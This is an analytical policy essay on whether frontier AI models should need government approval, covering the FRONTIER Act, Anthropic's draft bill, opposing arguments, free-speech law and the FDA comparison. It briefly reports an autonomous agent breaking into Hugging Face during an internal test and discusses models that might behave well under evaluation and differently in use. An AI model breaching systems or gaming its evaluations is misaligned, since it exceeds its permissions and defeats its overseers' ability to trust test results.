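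Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the President, from restricting a frontier model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not repeat the improvised suspension of June 2026 for that reason, but they could still try to justify one on other grounds, such as trade policy.

Section 9 bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the section targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It does not affect general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, or laws that protect children.

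### Licences for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to hold licences, but developers can release a model without waiting for approval. The closest thing to a licence for developers is the registration rule in Section 4, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's name, address, main owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no stated ground for refusing it, so the filing is a notification. The penalty for ignoring the rule is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking the safety duties.

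An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The lack of a standard is a problem here too, because an official who does not know how to judge a model will struggle to judge a method for judging models. But while an approval law with no standard stops releases, the FRONTIER Act lets them continue. Its duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work, so if no applicant qualifies, verification never starts. Supporters of the bill can reply that the audits, reports and emergency orders would apply in the meantime.

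Developers would choose and pay their verifiers. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares such private testing firms to the credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad ones. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new regulation, would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation with independent standards and long experience of how products fail.

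The bill includes a safeguard against the rating-agency problem. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. However, the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless verifier would risk losing its business but not having to pay damages. Even so, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that favours compulsory audits, who had criticised the June draft, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

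### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill in Congress. The bill also relies on testing, disclosure and outside evaluation, and it sets the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators who find an imminent danger. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

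The drafts differ most on who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's, only a federal judge in Washington could order a suspension, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order a suspension first and defend it later. Requiring a judge protects a company from a hasty or politically motivated order. Anthropic has had reason to worry about such orders, since the June restrictions kept two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. But a dangerous model would stay in use during the court proceedings. Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

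*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News) notes that Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted, and that the bill sets a high bar of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Anthropic's stake in the bill is a reason to read it closely, but does not show that it is wrong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, judged it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (Reuters). The draft would also override some state laws. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the override is consistent with that position only if this bill counts as strong.

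A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

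The waiting period brings this plan close to a licence. If officials can forbid the next step before the period ends, the rule is a licence with a deadline for their decision, though it governs the model's use inside the company instead of its sale. If they can only observe, it is a notification requirement with a delay. The power to block training is also stronger than anything in the October draft as Reuters described it, which required an imminent danger and a judge's involvement. It is still weaker than Salvador's scheme in *Certified Safe*, where a developer may not begin training until an agency agrees.

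### What Congress has done since July

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena).

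Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under that duty, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This goes beyond an emergency order because the Secretary would not first have to find an imminent danger. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

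In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that comes closer to requiring approval. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it calls for federal standards and for independent audits to verify that developers meet them before releasing a covered model. If developers that fail the audit may not release the model, the framework is a form of licensing in which private auditors do the examining.

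The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November election. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only weaker state laws, so California's could survive if it was at least as protective. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that no bill text had followed. The revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and Obernolte had not agreed to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change matters for the bill's prospects because a single national rulebook was a large part of what it offered the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump, whose signature any bill would need, has encouraged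 companies to police themselves, and that the accord the main AI executives signed with him in September is voluntary.

### Would an order come in time?

An emergency power to stop a model is useful only if someone sees the danger in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the kind of incident that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast's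 account implies.

The FRONTIER Act would do better here, since its orders extend to development and internal use. Its threshold is also lower than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is still some way off, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would qualify before anyone had tried to make one. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order before finishing a technical assessment and, in urgent cases, without warning the company.

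A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, and companies would argue for that. Under the broad reading, almost any model with a serious dangerous ability would meet the test, and a Secretary who used the power freely could in effect veto releases without a published standard.

The objection is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. An order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with it, and by default covers modified versions of the model, but it is useful only if it comes before publication. A very large developer's verifier would probably know about the model by then, because the verifier has continuing access to the company's records. A frontier developer below the billion-dollar tier has no verifier and may publish its transparency report on the day of release, so the Secretary might not learn of the model until that day, when an order would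 come too late.

Another weakness is that the Secretary may hesitate, and the model stays in use until an order comes. The President can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the bill lets the Secretary decide whether to act without the agreement of the Under Secretary, who knows the subject. A verifier's referral would not set a deadline for a decision. A slow decision may still be good enough for a hosted model that does harm gradually, since the company can switch the model off when the order comes.

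Congress could narrow the gap without licensing every model by requiring developers to give notice some weeks before they publish a frontier model's weights. The Secretary would then have time to examine the model and issue an order. For that one kind of release, the rule would again be a licence with a deadline for the government's decision, and the government would need examiners who could meet it.

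## The case against government vetting of models

Some writers would not give any authority this power, even for published weights and with a deadline. They would let developers decide what to release, and use the law against people who do harm with it. Most work for free-market or civil-liberties groups, but one of the earliest versions of the argument came from two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also distrusted the big AI companies.

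### Regulating uses instead of models

An examiner who tests a model before release can find out what it can do, but not who will use it or for what purpose. A model that can find software flaws is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. On this view, rules should apply where the use is known. For example, a medical regulator can set accuracy standards for diagnostic tools, and a court can make whoever causes damage pay for it. Daniel Castro applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). Criminals already exploit insecure code and outdated systems without advanced AI, and fixing these weaknesses would protect against all attackers, including those using foreign models.

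Kapoor and Narayanan objected to licensing mainly on practical grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). Only law-abiding companies would apply for a licence, so officials would have to monitor data centres to catch malicious groups training without one. As training got cheaper, they would have to monitor ever smaller projects. The cost of training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, was trained on 384 chips in 60 days, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Licensing would therefore work for a few years at most.

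The Falcon figure is weaker evidence than it seems. At the rate Heim and Koessler give for the same chip, that training run took at most about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 at which most American proposals would start to apply. Those proposals are meant for the newest models, which few companies can afford to train, and would not have covered Falcon.

The prediction that any given ability will spread is harder to rebut. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) sees the debate that followed as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what AI can do. An American licensing law could bind companies that host K3 for American customers, but it could not control Moonshot's decision to publish the weights.

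In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. By November 2026 they had moved closer to the people they once argued against. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want defences that work after a model has spread, and they call society's resilience the most neglected of these.

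They also grant that slowing change can buy valuable time. This weakens the 2023 argument that a delay of a few years isn't worth the trouble. If the time is valuable, the disagreement is about what governments and companies would do with it.

Rules on uses also have trouble with the harms that worry advocates of licensing most. No sector regulator oversees someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen, the law already forbids murder, and a terrorist will not have the money to compensate the victims. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened while a developer was testing its own agent, with no customer or application involved. Rules on uses are probably better targeted than any review of the model when a business stands between the model and the public, as in lending, hiring or medicine. Otherwise, the developer is the only party a rule can usefully bind.

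### Incumbents and regulatory capture

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Out of Control, 2026) says that large companies can pay lawyers and compliance staff and survive a late launch, but start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the resulting market concentration creates its own risks. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single vulnerability exposes them all. If employers all screen applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan said the 2023 lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

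Advocates of licensing reply that a threshold for computation or revenue, like those in the state laws, exempts small firms. No university laboratory comes near 10^26 operations in training a model, and a company that can afford a training run of that size can also afford lawyers.

Exempting models below a threshold would spare most start-ups, but not a company trying to compete at the frontier. That company would have to cross the threshold, and it would face its first review with less money and experience than rivals that had already been through several. A small firm that builds on another company's open weights could also be harmed, even if it were exempt itself, because it would lose access to new models if licensing stopped their weights from being published.

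The first two objections are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce cannot keep competitors out. Both can be true only if law-abiding challengers give up while criminals and foreign laboratories carry on. That could happen, but it is a narrower claim than either objection alone, and exemptions for small firms narrow it further.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the capture theory neatly either. Altman had turned against licensing by June 2026, but a company that wanted it mainly to hold back rivals would have had more reason to support it as those rivals caught up. The charge of capture can still apply to measures that companies now support, such as Anthropic's draft bill. A bill's text is better evidence of capture than who sponsored it, and the useful test is whether the bill would cost the sponsor less than it would cost everyone else.

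### Favour and punishment

Castro's main objection is that once companies need permission to release models, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance, according to The Eternally Radical Idea's *Examining the free speech fallout at UVU, The Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Castro argues that the dispute would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up everything Anthropic sold. Companies would learn to compete on their standing with officials instead of the quality of their models.

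The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that Washington already has this power in a cruder form. After the June restrictions on Anthropic, a senior official on a White House AI task force said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". No statute sets the criteria, and the executive branch does not have to publish its reasons. Any president could therefore punish a company for a model that seemed "too woke" and justify it on safety grounds.

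Even nonpartisan officials can be too timid to approve a model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) suggests that an agency might refuse a model that gives professional advice, for fear of upsetting professional licensing boards.

The best answer to Cato comes from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. His *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026) supports approval for the leading laboratories' biggest models, under formal procedures that are hard to abuse. Governments that refuse to prepare such procedures end up improvising in a crisis, with worse results. A licensing statute could supply the criteria, reasons and appeals that Cato complains are missing.

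A statute can't supply the missing safety standard, though. Officials who don't know what would justify approval can refuse it for a political reason and give a technical one, and a court that defers to their expertise will seldom catch them. Licensing also makes punishment easier to hide than an emergency order does, because when a model can't be released without approval, the government only has to delay the application.

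### Models as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) traces the doctrine. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of the guarantee of a free press. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge did block an article that the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material,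 so no higher court ruled on it.

Licensing is not a flat ban, and courts sometimes allow it even for speech. Much of the law on the conditions it must meet comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censor. Mark and Scher list four safeguards: clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. A rule that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content, does not need these safeguards.

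These safeguards would remove much of what advocates of approval want. The government would again bear the burden of proof, officials would need a standard that nobody has yet written, and they would have to answer every application. A licence with all four safeguards would resemble an emergency order with a short waiting period.

All this matters only if releasing a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. The best-known case on software concerns Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who needed a licence in the 1990s to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. Two other appeals courts later agreed that source code can be expressive,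 although one, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

The First Amendment argument is weaker for weights than for source code. People write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that a training process produces and no engineer can read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares them to the machine code that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left out of its ruling. Rozenshtein also cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply to the claim that anything that conveys information is speech. Kerr argues that this would make every object speech, since handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works.

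The text a model produces looks much more like speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company invoked the First Amendment, but the judge refused to dismiss the case, saying the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, which left the question open. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, calls the judge's reasoning wrong and argues mainly from the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. If people have a right to read that, Barthold argues, they have a right to read what a chatbot writes. Barthold also argues that the companies have rights, because choosing training data and setting guardrails is a kind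 of editing.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) argues against the First Amendment objection to California's SB 1047. A chatbot can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which its makers probably know nothing, so its answer is not their message or the user's. On this view, a model is a tool for expression, which courts protect less strongly than expression itself. A safety rule targets what the tool can do, and it can be lawful even if it limits some expression, just as a ban on fires in a dry year is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy.

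The distinction between speech and conduct is harder to apply when the conduct consists of text. An examiner checks for help with bioweapons by reading what the model writes, so a court could treat vetting as regulation of content. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test it seldom passes. Mark and Scher, who favour approval regulation, think the government could pass it in this case. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

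Whether a licensing regime survives in court will probably depend on what its tests cover. A licence based on tests for weapons, cyberattacks and escape from control would have a fair chance, but one based on tests for bias or misinformation would have very little. Salvador's scheme allows for requirements on bias, which makes it more open to legal challenge than it needs to be. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing regime for weights include First Amendment protections from the start, since nobody knows how the courts will rule.

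An informal arrangement does not avoid the problem either. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), and repeated in 2024, that officials who use threats to suppress speech are in effect imposing prior restraint. A company that delayed a model under government pressure could rely on those cases if it dared to sue and a court accepted that the model was speech.

Disclosure rules face a related challenge, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Lawfare reported in June 2026. The speech argument therefore does not favour every compliance rule over a licence.

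### Voluntary tests, existing law and the courts

Instead of requiring government approval, Castro would increase funding for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, and keep its access to new models voluntary. Out of Control also recommends technical standards, shared information about threats, early access for cybersecurity defenders, and a rapid response to concrete dangers. This approach would be easy to start because most major developers already take part in voluntary testing, but it gives the least protection if a company stops cooperating. Castro also warns that the government, a large customer of these companies, could use what it learns to set contract terms that amount to informal control.

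These writers would rely on existing law for most harms. Coleman (2026), in a presentation to Kentucky legislators, pointed to defamation, fraud, consumer protection and civil rights law, and advised against rules written specifically for AI. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a new AI regulator would overlap with agencies that already have authority in their fields. It favors incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, which is closer to compliance regulation than to leaving developers alone.

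This alternative relies mainly on liability, which divides the opponents of licensing. Nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers are under way in the United States, according to a count cited in FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026). Plaintiffs rely more on claims that the product was defective than on negligence, which is harder to prove. These cases worry FIRE, a free-speech group. It cites two foragers who trusted a mushroom encyclopedia in 1988, needed liver transplants, and sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim because the ideas in a book, unlike its binding, are not a product. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as defective products, FIRE expects developers to block whole subjects, from medicine to household chemicals, to avoid lawsuits.

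A writer who calls model output fully protected speech, and also wants lawsuits to replace licences, has to explain how the lawsuits would survive a free-speech defence. One answer is to sue over a product's design instead of its words. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on that ground, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, and Meta expects to overturn the verdict on appeal. FIRE accepts that an agent's actions in the world may not deserve the same protection as a model's answer to a question. That distinction would let a victim sue over an agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but it would also weaken the constitutional objection to licensing such agents.

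## How far the comparison with the FDA holds

Gary Marcus made the comparison with the FDA at a 2023 hearing, and others still make it. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, called for the same kind of approval system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). People who invoke the FDA often mean only that somebody should check a product before the public gets it. But drug approval has several stages, each with its own timeline, and it relies on facts about drugs that may not be true of frontier models.

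### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, it sends the FDA the results, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. The trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these, unless the agency objects. If reviewers think the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if reviewers have too little information to judge the risk, the agency can order a clinical hold, which stops the trials until the company resolves the problem. Holds are uncommon. The FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?* counts 1,410 first applications in the year from October 2012. The agency held 125 of them, about 9%, within the 30 days, and more than half of those came off hold within a year.

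Testing on people normally goes through three phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and design the final trials | About 33% |
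| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether patients benefit, and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter the first phase get through the third. The company and the agency agree on the endpoints, the measurements that will show whether the drug works. An endpoint may be survival or a surrogate that doctors can measure sooner, such as tumour size.

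From the 1960s the FDA's standard for approving a drug was two large final trials. Congress allowed exceptions in 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that many recent drugs reached the market with one trial. In February 2026 two of the agency's leaders made one trial the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) says the company still needs supporting evidence, which can come from animal studies, similar drugs or patients' records.

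The company then applies to sell the drug. The application must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. The agency has 60 days to turn away an incomplete application. A full review takes 6 to 10 months, and the target is four months shorter for drugs that promise a significant improvement in treating a serious disease, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020). If the agency misses its target, the drug stays off the market, whereas a trial can start if the FDA does not respond.

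After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects, searches health records and often asks the company for further studies. This oversight is weaker than the review before approval. Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study drugs approved in 2008, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite. To withdraw an approval, the agency normally has to give the company notice and offer it a hearing. The health secretary can suspend an approval at once, but only after finding an imminent hazard.

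### Shorter routes for medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest and most innovative, Class III, have needed approval based on safety and effectiveness data since a 1976 law, as Carpenter (2024) explains in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper with Ezell. Many lower-risk devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This is officially called "premarket notification", but it is a licence because the maker has to wait for the FDA to agree.

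Software that learns from data raises another difficulty, because its maker will want to keep improving it. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a device maker submit a change plan with its application, listing the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes in brain scans could retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as it still met the accuracy target in the plan. A change outside the plan would need a new application.

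Clearance by similarity is of little use for frontier models, which are sold on their ability to do things earlier models cannot. It might suit models just behind the frontier. If a new model is no more capable than several that the public has used for a year, a regulator could clear it on that basis and assign its examiners to other models.

### Frontier models against the conditions for approval

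Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on conditions that the FDA did not create alone. The product and the firm must be identifiable, the risks must be measurable, and outsiders must be able to see that development and testing are happening. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter control of the industry, adds that the regulator needs to know what the product is for.

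Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model can change after its developer has trained it, and each change may alter the risk. Suppose a company gets approval for a model in March, lets it browse the web in May, gives it more time to reason in July, and allows a customer to retrain it on chemistry papers in August. If every change needs approval, the reviewers will never catch up. If the company needs approval only for the original model, nobody will be using the approved version by autumn. And if the August version causes an accident, officials will have to guess whether the other versions share its fault.

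The lack of a defined intended use is an equally serious problem for the analogy. AI Now Institute points out that nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model, and that its makers seldom make specific claims that a trial could check. Out of Control, which opposes approval, makes the same complaint and adds that models often last only 10 to 15 months, which is shorter than many final drug trials. A defender of the analogy can reply that American doctors lawfully prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never reviewed. But doctors are trained and can lose their licences, and insurers can refuse to pay, whereas anyone with an account can use a model without going through someone in a similar position.

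The conditions hold least well for estimating harm. Drug reviewers know where to look, because many drugs strain the liver and researchers have measured liver damage for decades. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since at that rate a trial of this size would miss it only about 5% of the time. This inference works because the trial's patients resemble the people who will take the drug later. Three thousand harmless answers from a model don't support a similar estimate of misuse, because people who want dangerous help choose their own questions and keep rewording them until one works.

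Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators may be unable even to list what could go wrong. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that people who set out to imagine disasters will always come up with a terrible one, so imagining one is not enough to justify the strictest rule.

The harm from a drug falls mainly on the patient who hopes to benefit, so the FDA can weigh the benefits against the risks for the same group of people. A model that helps someone make a weapon harms strangers who never accepted that risk in return for a benefit. A model can also cause harm before release, or even if its developer decides against release, because a thief can copy its weights, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers almost nobody.

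Drugs are also hard to test in secret. The FDA has a record of every drug under study in the United States, hospitals and funders know about the trials, and insurers seldom pay for unlisted medicines. AI developers run many of their tests in-house and may not record them all. Big training runs are easier to detect because they need large data centres, whose owners can notice them. Close supervision takes many staff. In banking, for example, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

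The remaining condition, one responsible maker, comes closest to holding. Each drug has a sponsor that files the application and is responsible for the drug, even if another laboratory discovered the molecule. Frontier models come from a few well-known companies, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can act as the sponsor. But if it publishes the weights, responsibility spreads to people who modify the model without the information or money to test it properly.

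None of this makes approval impossible, as the paper says. Better tests and closer supervision could bring about some of the conditions, but a general-purpose model would still have no single intended use.

### What a safety test can prove

A regulator with full access to a model would still have to decide what test results justify approving it. A drug trial can measure the outcome that patients care about. Tests for catastrophic risk have to rely on proxies, such as a model's skill at planning laboratory work or breaking into a practice network, because no one can run a trial in which the outcome is an engineered pandemic.

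Medicine also uses stand-in measures, called surrogate endpoints. Researchers can check whether shrinking a tumour leads to longer life, because they have followed many patients long enough to see both. No one can check how an AI model's score on a virology test relates to deaths from AI-assisted weapons, because no such deaths are on record. Experts therefore have to set the pass mark by judgement, and this will remain the case unless such deaths occur.

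Capability tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into the practice network without help has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been given poor instructions or too little time. Carpenter and Ezell list other ways tests can mislead, such as when test questions have leaked into the training data and raised the score. So finding a dangerous ability can justify refusing a model, but finding none gives weaker support for approving it.

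They also mention that training might teach an advanced model to behave well during tests and differently in use. Pharmacology has no counterpart to this problem, because a molecule acts the same way in a trial as it does after it is sold. Examiners who suspected that a model had learned to do this could not tell whether a good result showed its ordinary behaviour, and a regulator that relied on the result would be guessing.

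Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding other kinds of evidence, such as trials in realistic settings and research on a model's internal workings. But when their paper appeared in 2024, researchers had often done the second kind of research only on small models, and the paper left open how much it would reveal about large ones.

A regulator could approve a model because it is too weak to do great damage. Capability tests can support that argument if the testers try hard to bring out everything the model can do. But the argument gets weaker with each new generation of models, and once it fails, an applicant would have to show that a highly capable model will behave well. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave later if training may have taught it to pass those tests.

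### Information, and the case for reviewing applications

In 2023, the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to ask whether AI needs an FDA. In its report, the institute takes no side on creating a new agency and calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It was most impressed by the knowledge the FDA has produced. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to sell them, and a field of expertise grew up around that requirement. A 2007 law also made the FDA publish the analysis behind its approvals. FDA staff analyze the companies' data themselves and sometimes reach different conclusions.

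The institute contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The company usually picks the methods and keeps the details private, and the exercise does not test whether the product has any benefits. The FDA assesses both the safety and the effectiveness of a drug, because it cannot weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers weigh the risks and benefits of whole models, but there is no agreed measure of either.

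On this account, review works best once someone has chosen a use for the AI. A regulator can test a tool that looks for tumours in chest X-rays much as it would test a drug, because the tool has a job, a group of patients and an obvious endpoint. The base model underneath has none of these. The AI Now Institute wants documentation of base models, including their training data, to be compulsory so that reviewers can assess the finished product properly. It suggests financial regulation as a better guide to base models' wider risks, since bank supervisors already plan for crises they could not detect by examining any single loan.

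In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The proposal takes its funding and governance from finance, but it would still end with approval of base models.

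The institute's division of labour has the same gap as rules on uses, because nobody reviews a dangerous request that someone makes directly to the base model, and better documentation would not stop that person.

The report also warns about the risk of having developers pay their examiners, which Marcus wanted in 2023 and the FRONTIER Act would require. Companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992. The fees keep the agency staffed, but it now has to submit its budget regularly to those companies, which gives the industry some leverage over its regulator.

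### Would the fit improve with time?

Defenders of the analogy point out that the FDA did not begin with its current methods. Vaccines had something like an approval rule from 1902, but other drugs had none until the 1930s, and makers did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. Merlin Stein, a co-author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, told Tech Policy Press in 2023 that the American system had taken a hundred years to build up, and argued that AI does not have that long, so the work should start at once. The history is also somewhat reassuring for people who fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA did, but they moved towards the American standard, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

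That history supports starting to regulate more strongly than it supports starting with a veto, which came only after scientists had learned how to test drugs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts how disasters prompted each step. Poisonings led to the 1938 law, and birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide led to the 1962 law. Advocates of licensing for AI want to prevent a disaster on that scale or larger, so they cannot wait for one to show what rules are needed. Carpenter and Ezell admit that their preference for gradual learning has this flaw, since the worst outcomes might be irreversible.

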